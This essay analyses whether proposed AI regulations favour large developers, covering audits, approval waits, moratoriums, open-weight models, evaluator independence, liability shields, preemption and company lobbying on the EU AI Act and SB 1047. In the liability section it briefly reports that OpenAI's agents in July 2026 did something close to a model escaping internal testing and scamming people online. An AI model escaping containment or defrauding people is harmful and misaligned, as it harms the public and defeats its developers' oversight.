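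When a browser opens a website, it also contacts the web addresses of the site's suppliers, so software can record which suppliers the site uses. The researchers visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France. They began with over 375,000 pairings of a website with a supplier.

| | All suppliers | Advertising suppliers |
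|---|---|---|
| Use by websites, one week after enforcement began | down 15% | down 24% |
| Market concentration, one week after | up 17% | up 25% |
| Use by websites, end of 2018 | back to its earlier level | down 6% |
| Market concentration, end of 2018 | back to its earlier level | up 6% |

Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained most. Three quarters of the fall in use came within two days of the deadline, which is strong evidence that the law caused it.

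The longer-term result is harder to interpret. Use of these suppliers had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no group of clearly unaffected websites to show what would have happened without the GDPR. Regulators also did little to enforce the law in this market, where they issued no fines until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to their old suppliers when they weren't penalized. The study didn't measure prices either, so it can't show whether customers paid more.

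The most useful finding for AI is that the websites themselves favoured large suppliers. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer one with a government licence or a well-known auditor, even if the law exempts smaller developers. An exempt developer would then avoid the cost of an audit but lose the bank's business. Regulators could reduce that effect by letting exempt developers volunteer for a cheaper version of the audit, perhaps with a public subsidy.

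The GDPR is a pessimistic comparison for the American frontier laws because it covers businesses of almost every size, whereas they reserve their heavier duties for a handful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several studies of the GDPR and finds that its overall costs were modest. One study found a 2.1% fall in technology companies' profits, and another estimated that production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, the extra burden on small firms is the more robust finding, and it recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

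### Audits, approval, pacing and a pause

The measures governments are considering would affect competitors in different ways. The table covers the case where each rule applies to every frontier developer in the country and small companies are exempt from audits.

| | Leader | Close follower | Open-weight developer | New entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Barely notices the cost | Pays a larger share of its revenue | Pays the same and can still publish | Pays nothing until it grows |
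| Approval before release | Waits, but keeps selling its old models | Waits with less income | May never get approval for its strongest models | Has nothing to sell while it waits |
| Pacing | Keeps its lead but grows more slowly | Finds it harder to overtake | Falls behind only if the limits apply to it | Can catch up if the limits apply only at the frontier |
| Moratorium | Keeps its present models but loses its next ones | Catches up or stays behind, depending on the design | The same, though its published models remain available | Can compete only if the limit is high enough |

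Requiring approval before release would be hardest on new entrants. During a three-month review, an established company could earn revenue from its existing products, while a startup that spends $100 million a year and has no product would use up $25 million. An agency could reduce this disadvantage by giving newcomers priority or setting a firm deadline, but it would also have to avoid rushing its reviews.

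The effect of an approval wait on a close follower depends on whether the follower has to wait too. Suppose it is four months behind the leader. If both companies wait three months, the follower's model still comes out four months after the leader's. If only the leader waits, the gap shrinks to one month. Leaders therefore have a commercial reason to want strict rules for everyone near the frontier. Applying the rules to followers also has a safety rationale, since a model released four months later is no less dangerous.

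Pacing can also favour companies behind the leader. Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a new model to build its successors. If better models speed up research, the company with the best model would lose the most by waiting.

#### Would a pause freeze the ranking?

A moratorium can either cap how capable models may become or stop new training at a level well below that of the models already in use. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter proposed a cap at the level of GPT-4. OpenAI, which already had that model, would have had to stop there while its competitors caught up. Under such a cap, a company four months behind the leader could catch up in four months, and the two would then have to compete on price and service.

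MIRI's draft treaty would come much closer to preserving the current ranking of companies. Companies could keep the models they already have, but a newcomer could not lawfully train a rival to them, because the treaty's limit on new models is far below the level of existing ones. The treaty would also restrict research that might let a newcomer catch up within the limit. MIRI has no commercial reason to favour OpenAI or Anthropic, but its treaty would protect them from new competitors more effectively than any audit law.

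A freeze could protect a leading company from rivals and still lose it money. Suppose the company earns $65 billion a year and would spend $50 billion next year training new models. A freeze saves it the $50 billion but costs it whatever extra revenue those models would have earned. Ignoring other costs, the company gains that year if its revenue would have grown by less than $50 billion, or about 77%. If its revenue would have doubled, the freeze costs it $15 billion.

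A freeze looks worse for the company over several years, because the lost growth compounds and the company may have to pay for chips it ordered before the freeze. The suspicion that AI companies would welcome a truce on training costs is therefore most plausible for a company whose growth has slowed. A freeze would protect the market share of a company that is still growing quickly, but would probably cost it more than competition would.

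### Open-weight models

Open-weight models put pressure on the leading companies' prices because customers can download them instead of paying for access to a closed model. A rule that kept open-weight models off the market would remove that pressure at once.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an influential case against such rules in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because the maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If a regulator demanded that guarantee before release, he argued, developers could meet it only by keeping the model to themselves and selling limited access. Power would become more concentrated, because the companies' staff, governments and anyone who stole the model would have its full power while everyone else had a restricted product. Howard wanted governments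 to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models.

Howard was right that requiring approval threatens open models more than closed ones, since an open-weight developer can't promise to monitor its users or recall the model. An audit of the company's safety practices would not create that problem. However, Howard's remedy, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, works less well against loss of control.

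Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that regulators should ask how much danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and ordinary internet searches. If closed models have had a hacking ability for months and software makers have used that time to fix the flaws it exploits, an open model with the same ability may add little danger. A regulator could therefore approve a closed release first and an open one later. Open developers would lose some sales because of the delay, but they would not be shut out of the market.

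*Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could make an open model safer before publishing it. The researchers removed material about biological threats from the training data, and the resulting models largely resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of further training. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. The models were small, but the result suggests that a regulator could set requirements that some open models could meet.

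Because the Frontier Act counts fine-tuning towards a model's training compute, it could also affect people who only adapt published models. A small firm that downloads a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and adjusts it slightly could arguably count as having trained a frontier model. It would then have to publish a report when it released the model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

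As a remedy, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes counting a modified model only if the fine-tuning uses more than 15% of the original training compute. By the paper's estimate of training costs, that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, which few small firms or university departments could afford. EU guidelines set a similar threshold at one third.

### Who pays the evaluators?

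Outside evaluators could also give some companies an advantage over others. An evaluator that depends on one company might pass its models quickly and delay a rival's, or reveal one company's plans to another. The case of Anthropic and Accenture shows how easily such ties arise.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the evaluation work, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 they announced a deal for Accenture to train 30,000 consultants to help its clients adopt Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

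On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, since a bad report on Claude could hurt its consulting business. Accenture also has ties to OpenAI, which make it less likely to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, its main rival. But a small developer that buys nothing from Accenture would have reason to worry that it favours both of them.

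METR comes closer to the researchers' standard. It says it takes no money from AI companies, and it would use its own funding for the evaluation work it was discussing with Anthropic. The doubts about METR concern its donors and its personal ties to Anthropic, neither of which the letter's minimum conditions mention. A rule requiring evaluators to publish their funding sources would let outsiders judge those ties.

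#### Rules for the evaluators

The Frontier Act has several provisions of this kind. A company could not hire a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and it could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result of the audit. Licensed verifiers, who would assess the very large developers, would have to report their funding sources and show that they were independent of the AI industry. They would send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft before officials saw it. The under secretary could also order another assessment to check the first.

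The ban on financial interests may or may not cover a consulting partnership like Accenture's. Lawmakers could settle this by adopting the researchers' wording on other commercial business, but that would exclude many large consulting firms and leave fewer evaluators.

The bill would also let each company choose and pay its verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, counts the verifiers' "competitive incentives" as an advantage. Competition should lower prices and improve testing methods, but verifiers might also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency. The threat of losing its licence may not stop a verifier from being too lenient, because officials may not discover the leniency until after an accident.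 A regulator could remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning verifiers to companies.

An industry-funded standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would have a similar weakness. FINRA, the model for that body, disciplines many brokers every year. But in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014), law professor Andrew Tuch found that it rarely disciplined investment bankers for their work on company mergers. FINRA may have seen less need to protect these bankers' clients, which are large companies that can hire good lawyers. The finding is still a warning that a self-regulatory body can be stricter with small firms than with the most powerful part of its industry.

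Public funding would reduce the companies' influence over evaluators, and a levy could pay for it without burdening small developers. If every covered company paid 0.3% of its revenue, a company with $65 billion in revenue would pay $195 million, about what Anthropic already plans to spend each year with Accenture. One with $500 million would pay $1.5 million. The law would have to fix the rate in advance, or the largest contributors could threaten to cut the budget after an unfavourable report.

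Evaluators could also be in short supply. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, even if there were still too few for every company. A leading company could then reserve most of the available experts and leave its rivals waiting. Accenture's deal with Anthropic isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will work with other developers too. But the Frontier Act wouldn't prevent exclusive deals in the future.

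The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their independence, whether they could meet demand and what kept new ones out. Congress would learn of a shortage within about a year, but Congress would have to pass another law to fix it unless the under secretary could do so through the licensing rules.

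## Would the proposed rules shift costs and liability onto others?

A company can profit from regulation without harming any competitor if the rules make someone else pay for its mistakes. Critics suspect AI companies of wanting laws that weaken injured people's right to sue, override stricter state rules or make taxpayers pay for the damage. Some also think warnings about extinction distract legislators from the harm AI already does.

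### Who pays when a model does harm?

Americans injured by a company usually sue under state law, much of which judges have developed case by case (the common law). To prove negligence, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Product liability can be stricter, because a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it was careful. But if the defect is in the design, the injured person often has to show that a safer design was practical. That would be hard to show for an AI model whose developer can't fully explain its behaviour.

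A company can normally cite its compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that the regulation was too weak. Compliance is a complete defence only if a law makes it one. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that a man injured by a burst heart catheter could not bring his state-law claims, because the FDA had approved the device. A year later it let a musician who had lost an arm keep the damages she had won from a drug company, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The medical device law expressly limited what states could require, while the drug law did not. A clause about state law in an AI bill could therefore determine whether approval protects the developer from lawsuits.

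Legislators can also create a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions.

#### The Illinois bill

In 2026, OpenAI supported a safe harbour bill in Illinois, Senate Bill 3444, which the Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham had introduced in February. The bill would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", including death or serious injury to 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired first reported OpenAI's support. A company spokesperson defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

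The exceptions do not cover negligence. Suppose a $40 million round of testing would have found a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A company that skips the test saves $40 million and exposes other people to an expected loss of $100 million. A court could well call that negligent, but recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and a company that never ran the test may not have known about the flaw. The threshold also means that a careless developer could owe the full cost of a $900 million accident but nothing for a $1.1 billion one.

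Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes two law professors who criticise SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University says that fault typically doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, so the bill sets the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University calls the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and make developers liable for certain serious harms to children. Experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and Illinois has since adopted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

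The argument for a narrower shield is better. *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares AI with railways, electricity and the internet. American law has limited how much the companies behind these technologies must pay when customers misuse them. An electricity company does not pay for what a burglar does with a power drill, and Anthropic could hardly insure everything its customers do with Claude. But the post argues that developers should still pay for their own failures, such as a model that escapes during internal testing and scams people online. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026. Even in such a case, SB 3444 would protect a developer that was merely careless, if the damage was large enough.

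Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, consider even a well-meant liability shield risky. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. It helped the internet grow, but they also blame it for disinformation and harm to children's mental health. Thirty years later, courts are getting around it by treating addictive features as design defects. Most lawyers think Section 230 does not cover text that a company's own model writes, so AI companies currently have no such protection.

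#### What the federal proposals would do

The main federal proposals do not support David Sacks's accusation in September that Altman and Amodei wanted an approval process that would override product liability.

| Proposal | Could people still sue a careless developer? |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Not for the largest harms, if it had published its reports |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Yes, and sometimes a careful one too |
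| Frontier Act, July 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill, autumn 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Yes, even if it had complied with the new rules |

Blackburn, a Republican, would go furthest. According to Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, her draft would let people bring negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against AI developers for financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. The draft would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

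In a passage of his November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault. This contradicts the charge that he wants a liability shield, but his standard is weaker than the no-fault standard Lior describes for highly dangerous activities. Under Amodei's proposal, if a disaster happened despite reasonable care, the victims would bear the loss.

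The Frontier Act contains no safe harbour for developers and leaves generally applicable state laws in force. It may also help people who sue developers, because the largest developers would have to keep unredacted assessments for at least five years, and a court could order them to hand these over.

The licensed evaluators would be much better protected. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of July 2026, nobody could sue an evaluator over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An evaluator that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Someone who lost a business but was not physically hurt could not sue the evaluator, however badly it had done its job.

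Few organisations would work as evaluators without some protection from liability, because an evaluator earning $50 million a year could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But if the developer could not pay either, the loss would stay with the victims. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. Congress paired that immunity with a fund for people injured by the medicines, but the Frontier Act has no such fund.

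### Can a federal law reduce regulation?

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can set a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling overrides stricter state rules, while a floor sets a minimum and leaves stricter rules in place.

A federal ceiling can reduce regulation even if most states have no rule for it to override. For example, the yearly audits that Illinois will require should also protect people in Ohio, which has no such law. If Congress set a ceiling that required only a published safety plan, many states would nominally gain a rule, but people across the country would lose the protection of the audits.

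#### From 99 to 1 to a federal floor

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and offered no federal rule in exchange. Its supporters had attached it to a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, as saying that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

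Federal pressure may still get states to change their laws, even though Butler is right that an order cannot repeal a statute. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement, which relies on notices to consumers, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law from the time he signed it.

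The White House then asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill that would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Two software trade groups supported the draft. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised its preemption clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

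July's Frontier Act narrowed the preemption to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Act targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would replace them with federal duties that are broadly similar or stronger, so it would probably not weaken regulation at first.

However, the preemption had no end date. A state could not have required developers to get a certificate or other approval showing that they had dealt with catastrophic risks. If the federal rules had become outdated and Congress had not updated them, the states could have done little about it.

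On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect the public better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet public. Floor preemption largely answers the objection that a weak federal rule would replace stronger state ones, but someone will have to decide which rule is stronger. A state might require more frequent but narrower audits, for example, and a developer could argue in court that the federal rule protects people better.

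Anthropic's position also moved. When a draft bill it had given to congressional offices leaked that autumn, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and come only with a very strong federal standard. He said the draft kept state liability law. But one precedent he cited for preemption was high-risk medical devices, the field in which federal approval blocked the catheter patient's lawsuit. Thezvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was not a very strong standard and was on balance weaker than the Frontier Act. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

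#### Fifty rulebooks and $600 billion

The technology industry says companies cannot reasonably follow a different set of rules in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. A startup that sells hiring software nationwide may have to study many of them.

This is a reasonable argument for common rules on everyday uses of AI. It is much weaker for frontier safety, where the heavier state duties fall on a handful of companies that can all afford good lawyers. Thezvi similarly sees room for preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier models.

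CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of economic output, so he is in effect assuming that state laws would hold back about $3.3 trillion in output, around 1% of the total over the decade. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, not on an independent estimate.

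*Be It Enacted*, a compromise proposed in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2025, would block several kinds of state AI law for three years, require frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, and leave the common law in place so that injured people could still sue. That would avoid the worst form of burden-shifting, but lawsuits are a poor substitute for audits if the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer.

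### Who pays for the regulator, and who gets the blame?

The Frontier Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. The fee would not pay for licensing evaluators, reviewing incident reports or preparing emergency orders, so taxpayers would probably pay for those.

The subsidy would be small. An office of 300 specialists, at $300,000 each, would cost $90 million a year, or about 70 cents per American household. Illinois plans to recover such costs from the companies, and Congress could do the same.

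The public would lose far more if a disaster cost more than the developer could pay. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that victims have some other protection. It calls on Congress to set up licensing, liability rules and financial backstops before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public.

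The article also cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If an accident bankrupted a company with such commitments, its suppliers could claim part of its remaining assets, leaving less for the victims.

Nuclear power is an example of a government openly sharing this risk. In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident because insurers would not cover the whole risk. Today each plant carries private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators would contribute to a common pool. Together these would provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to cover anything beyond that. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion.

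A similar pool for AI would let victims claim against more than one company's assets and give each developer a reason to worry about the others' safety. But a cap on the industry's total payment would shift the worst losses to the public, as SB 3444 would in a cruder way.

#### Would approval make the government responsible?

A company whose model had passed a government review would cite the review after an accident, but that would not usually make the government liable. People can sue the United States for many careless acts by its employees, but not for decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgement. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this exception to the aviation authorities, who had certified a Boeing 707 without inspecting every part. A fire that started in one of the plane's lavatories had killed more than 120 people.

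The exception does not protect officials who skip a step that the law requires. In 1988 the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without first receiving the required test data. An AI law that gave the agency specific duties would therefore expose taxpayers to more liability than one that relied on officials' judgement, but it would also give the agency a stronger reason to do its job.

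Approval does not always protect the company either. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes, and critics blamed the agency for relying too much on Boeing's own engineers. Boeing still agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal case, with most of the money going to airlines.

The Frontier Act would make it harder to establish who was responsible for harm, because the developer could say that it had followed a licensed evaluator's advice. An injured person could still sue the developer, but the developer would then use the favourable assessment as evidence of care.

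### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

People can also be harmed when legislators ignore them. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If that criticism is right, the companies' warnings draw attention away from victims of fraud or biased hiring software.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds several steps in the complaint doubtful, including the claim that talk of extinction brings hype and investment to AI. ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and may also have caused the talk of extinction. But the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate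 themselves.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In a 2025 article in PNAS, they report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. In every case, people were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

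Hoes and Gilardi used large samples and registered their plans in advance, so their results are good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. But reading a headline in a survey is very different from years of news coverage. The respondents also did not have to choose between the risks, whereas a legislature has limited hearings and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments leave open how the debate affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

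The 2026 bills give mixed evidence about legislators. Illinois's SB 3261 covered both child safety and catastrophic risk, so the two need not compete. The Frontier Act deals only with catastrophes but lets states keep protecting children and enforcing civil rights law against businesses that use AI. In Colorado, the pressure on a law about present harms came from lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, not from people worried about extinction.

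Schonander and MacCarthy want Congress to legislate on catastrophic risks and consumer harms and leave energy use and jobs "for another day", because a narrow focus could win support from both parties. This may be sensible politics, but people who lose their jobs to AI would have to wait for another bill.

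## What have the companies done when real bills were on the table?

A company can call for regulation in general without committing itself to anything. Its position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants, because the bill might pass and impose costs on it. Three common explanations for why AI companies ask for rules predict different patterns of support for and opposition to bills.

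- A company that wants to keep out competitors should back costly rules that bind its smaller rivals, and oppose exemptions for them.
- A company that wants to avoid regulation should praise rules in general but oppose specific ones, or ask for weaker versions.
- A company that is sincerely worried should back rules that cost it something.

The amendments a company requests help show whether it is trying to keep competitors out or to avoid regulation. In the first case it would want the bill to cover more developers, and in the second it would want the bill to require less of them. Timing also matters, because a company risks little by supporting a bill that legislators have already passed.

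### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places strict duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. In 2022 European officials were deciding whether to include general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 in that class. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had lobbied against including them.

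Three OpenAI employees raised the issue with Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also wanted legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose output people could mistake for human work. It asked for exceptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions, and for permission to make safety updates without a long official assessment.

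The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties instead of treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

This record fits a company trying to avoid regulation much better than one trying to build a barrier against competitors. Strict duties on every general-purpose model would have been harder on a small developer than on OpenAI, so a company looking for a barrier should have welcomed them. But OpenAI's white paper came before ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, so the company could have changed its mind. Altman's remarks in May 2023 suggest that it had not changed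 much. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU AI Act, then withdrew the remark. It is also unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered, because Google and Microsoft wanted much the same thing.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to set up safety procedures before training, then assess the model's risks and submit to an outside audit before using or releasing it. A new state division would have overseen them. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, as Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported, and the companies then focused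 on the Assembly and Governor Gavin Newsom.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies should handle biological and nuclear dangers, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would have backed a federal AI safety institute, shared research resources and trained workers, but none would have placed a safety duty on OpenAI.

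Google opposed California's AI regulation bill unless it was amended, and Meta had "concerns", according to a committee analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Meta told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California at a time where we should be promoting it", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

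#### The investors' objection

Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, opposed the bill on behalf of startups. The firm told Wiener that large companies had large legal teams to handle the rules, whereas startups would need expensive outside counsel (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Executives would have had to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The firm also objected to the fines, which were 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

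Its argument about coverage was mixed. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many startups had already raised more than that, but money raised from investors is not the same as money spent on training one model. Its case was stronger for people who adapt existing models, because the bill's limits on fine-tuning depended on computing power, not cost. Even so, it could name only three models that exceeded that limit or probably did, from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It expected the number to grow quickly, and compared the threshold to the supercomputer export limits of the 1990s, which today's smartphones would exceed.

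Andreessen Horowitz wrote in a letter that the bill would handicap startups "to the benefit of big tech", and also that nearly every major developer and investor had objected to it. Both could be true if the bill would have hurt everyone but hurt small companies more. But if the largest companies had seen the bill as a way to protect their market, at least one of them should have supported it. Transformer found that no Big Tech company had done so publicly, and that all the major AI companies were lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade groups that were.

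#### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic belonged to one of those trade groups but took its own position. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. The most important change would stop the state from suing developers over inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred. Developers would have to publish a plan and be honest about following it, but could decide what it contained. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

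Anthropic also wanted to:

- abolish the proposed state division, and let an existing agency raise the coverage threshold;
- give developers 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours;
- narrow the protection for whistleblowers to employees reporting false statements or breaches of the safety plan;
- drop the rule that cloud companies must check who is buying large amounts of computing power;
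- exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million, or less than 10% of a model's original cost, on fine-tuning it.

Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. That is a fair argument against detailed rules, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot recover more than the developer owns.

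The requests count against the idea that Anthropic wanted a barrier to entry. It asked for the bill to cover fewer developers, and its fine-tuning exemption would have helped the startups that Andreessen Horowitz was worried about. Most of the requests look more like attempts to avoid regulation. However, Anthropic also accepted that developers could share liability for a catastrophe partly caused by someone else's misuse of their model, and a company interested only in avoiding regulation would have had no reason to offer that.

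Legislators adopted many of the changes and rejected others. In a second letter, which Amodei sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The company still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. The letter was much weaker than an endorsement, but OpenAI's letter of the same day opposed the bill.

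Amodei also predicted in that letter that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once developers' methods were better established. In June 2026, just under two years later, he proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation. His change of position is not good evidence of opportunism, since he had said in advance what would prompt it.

#### Musk's support and Newsom's veto

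Elon Musk backed the bill on 26 August. In a post that Fortune (2024) quotes, he said the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill because of the risk to the public. He had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years, and the bill would probably have applied to his own company, xAI. Since xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, he may also have welcomed new duties for the companies ahead of it.

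Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. Andreessen Horowitz had feared that the bill would cover small developers, but Newsom thought that leaving them out might give the public a false sense of security.

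Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His stated reasons are therefore little evidence that the companies persuaded him. He did share their worry about innovation, however, and a governor would be unlikely to admit yielding to lobbyists. Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill.

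### 2025: one federal rule or several state ones?

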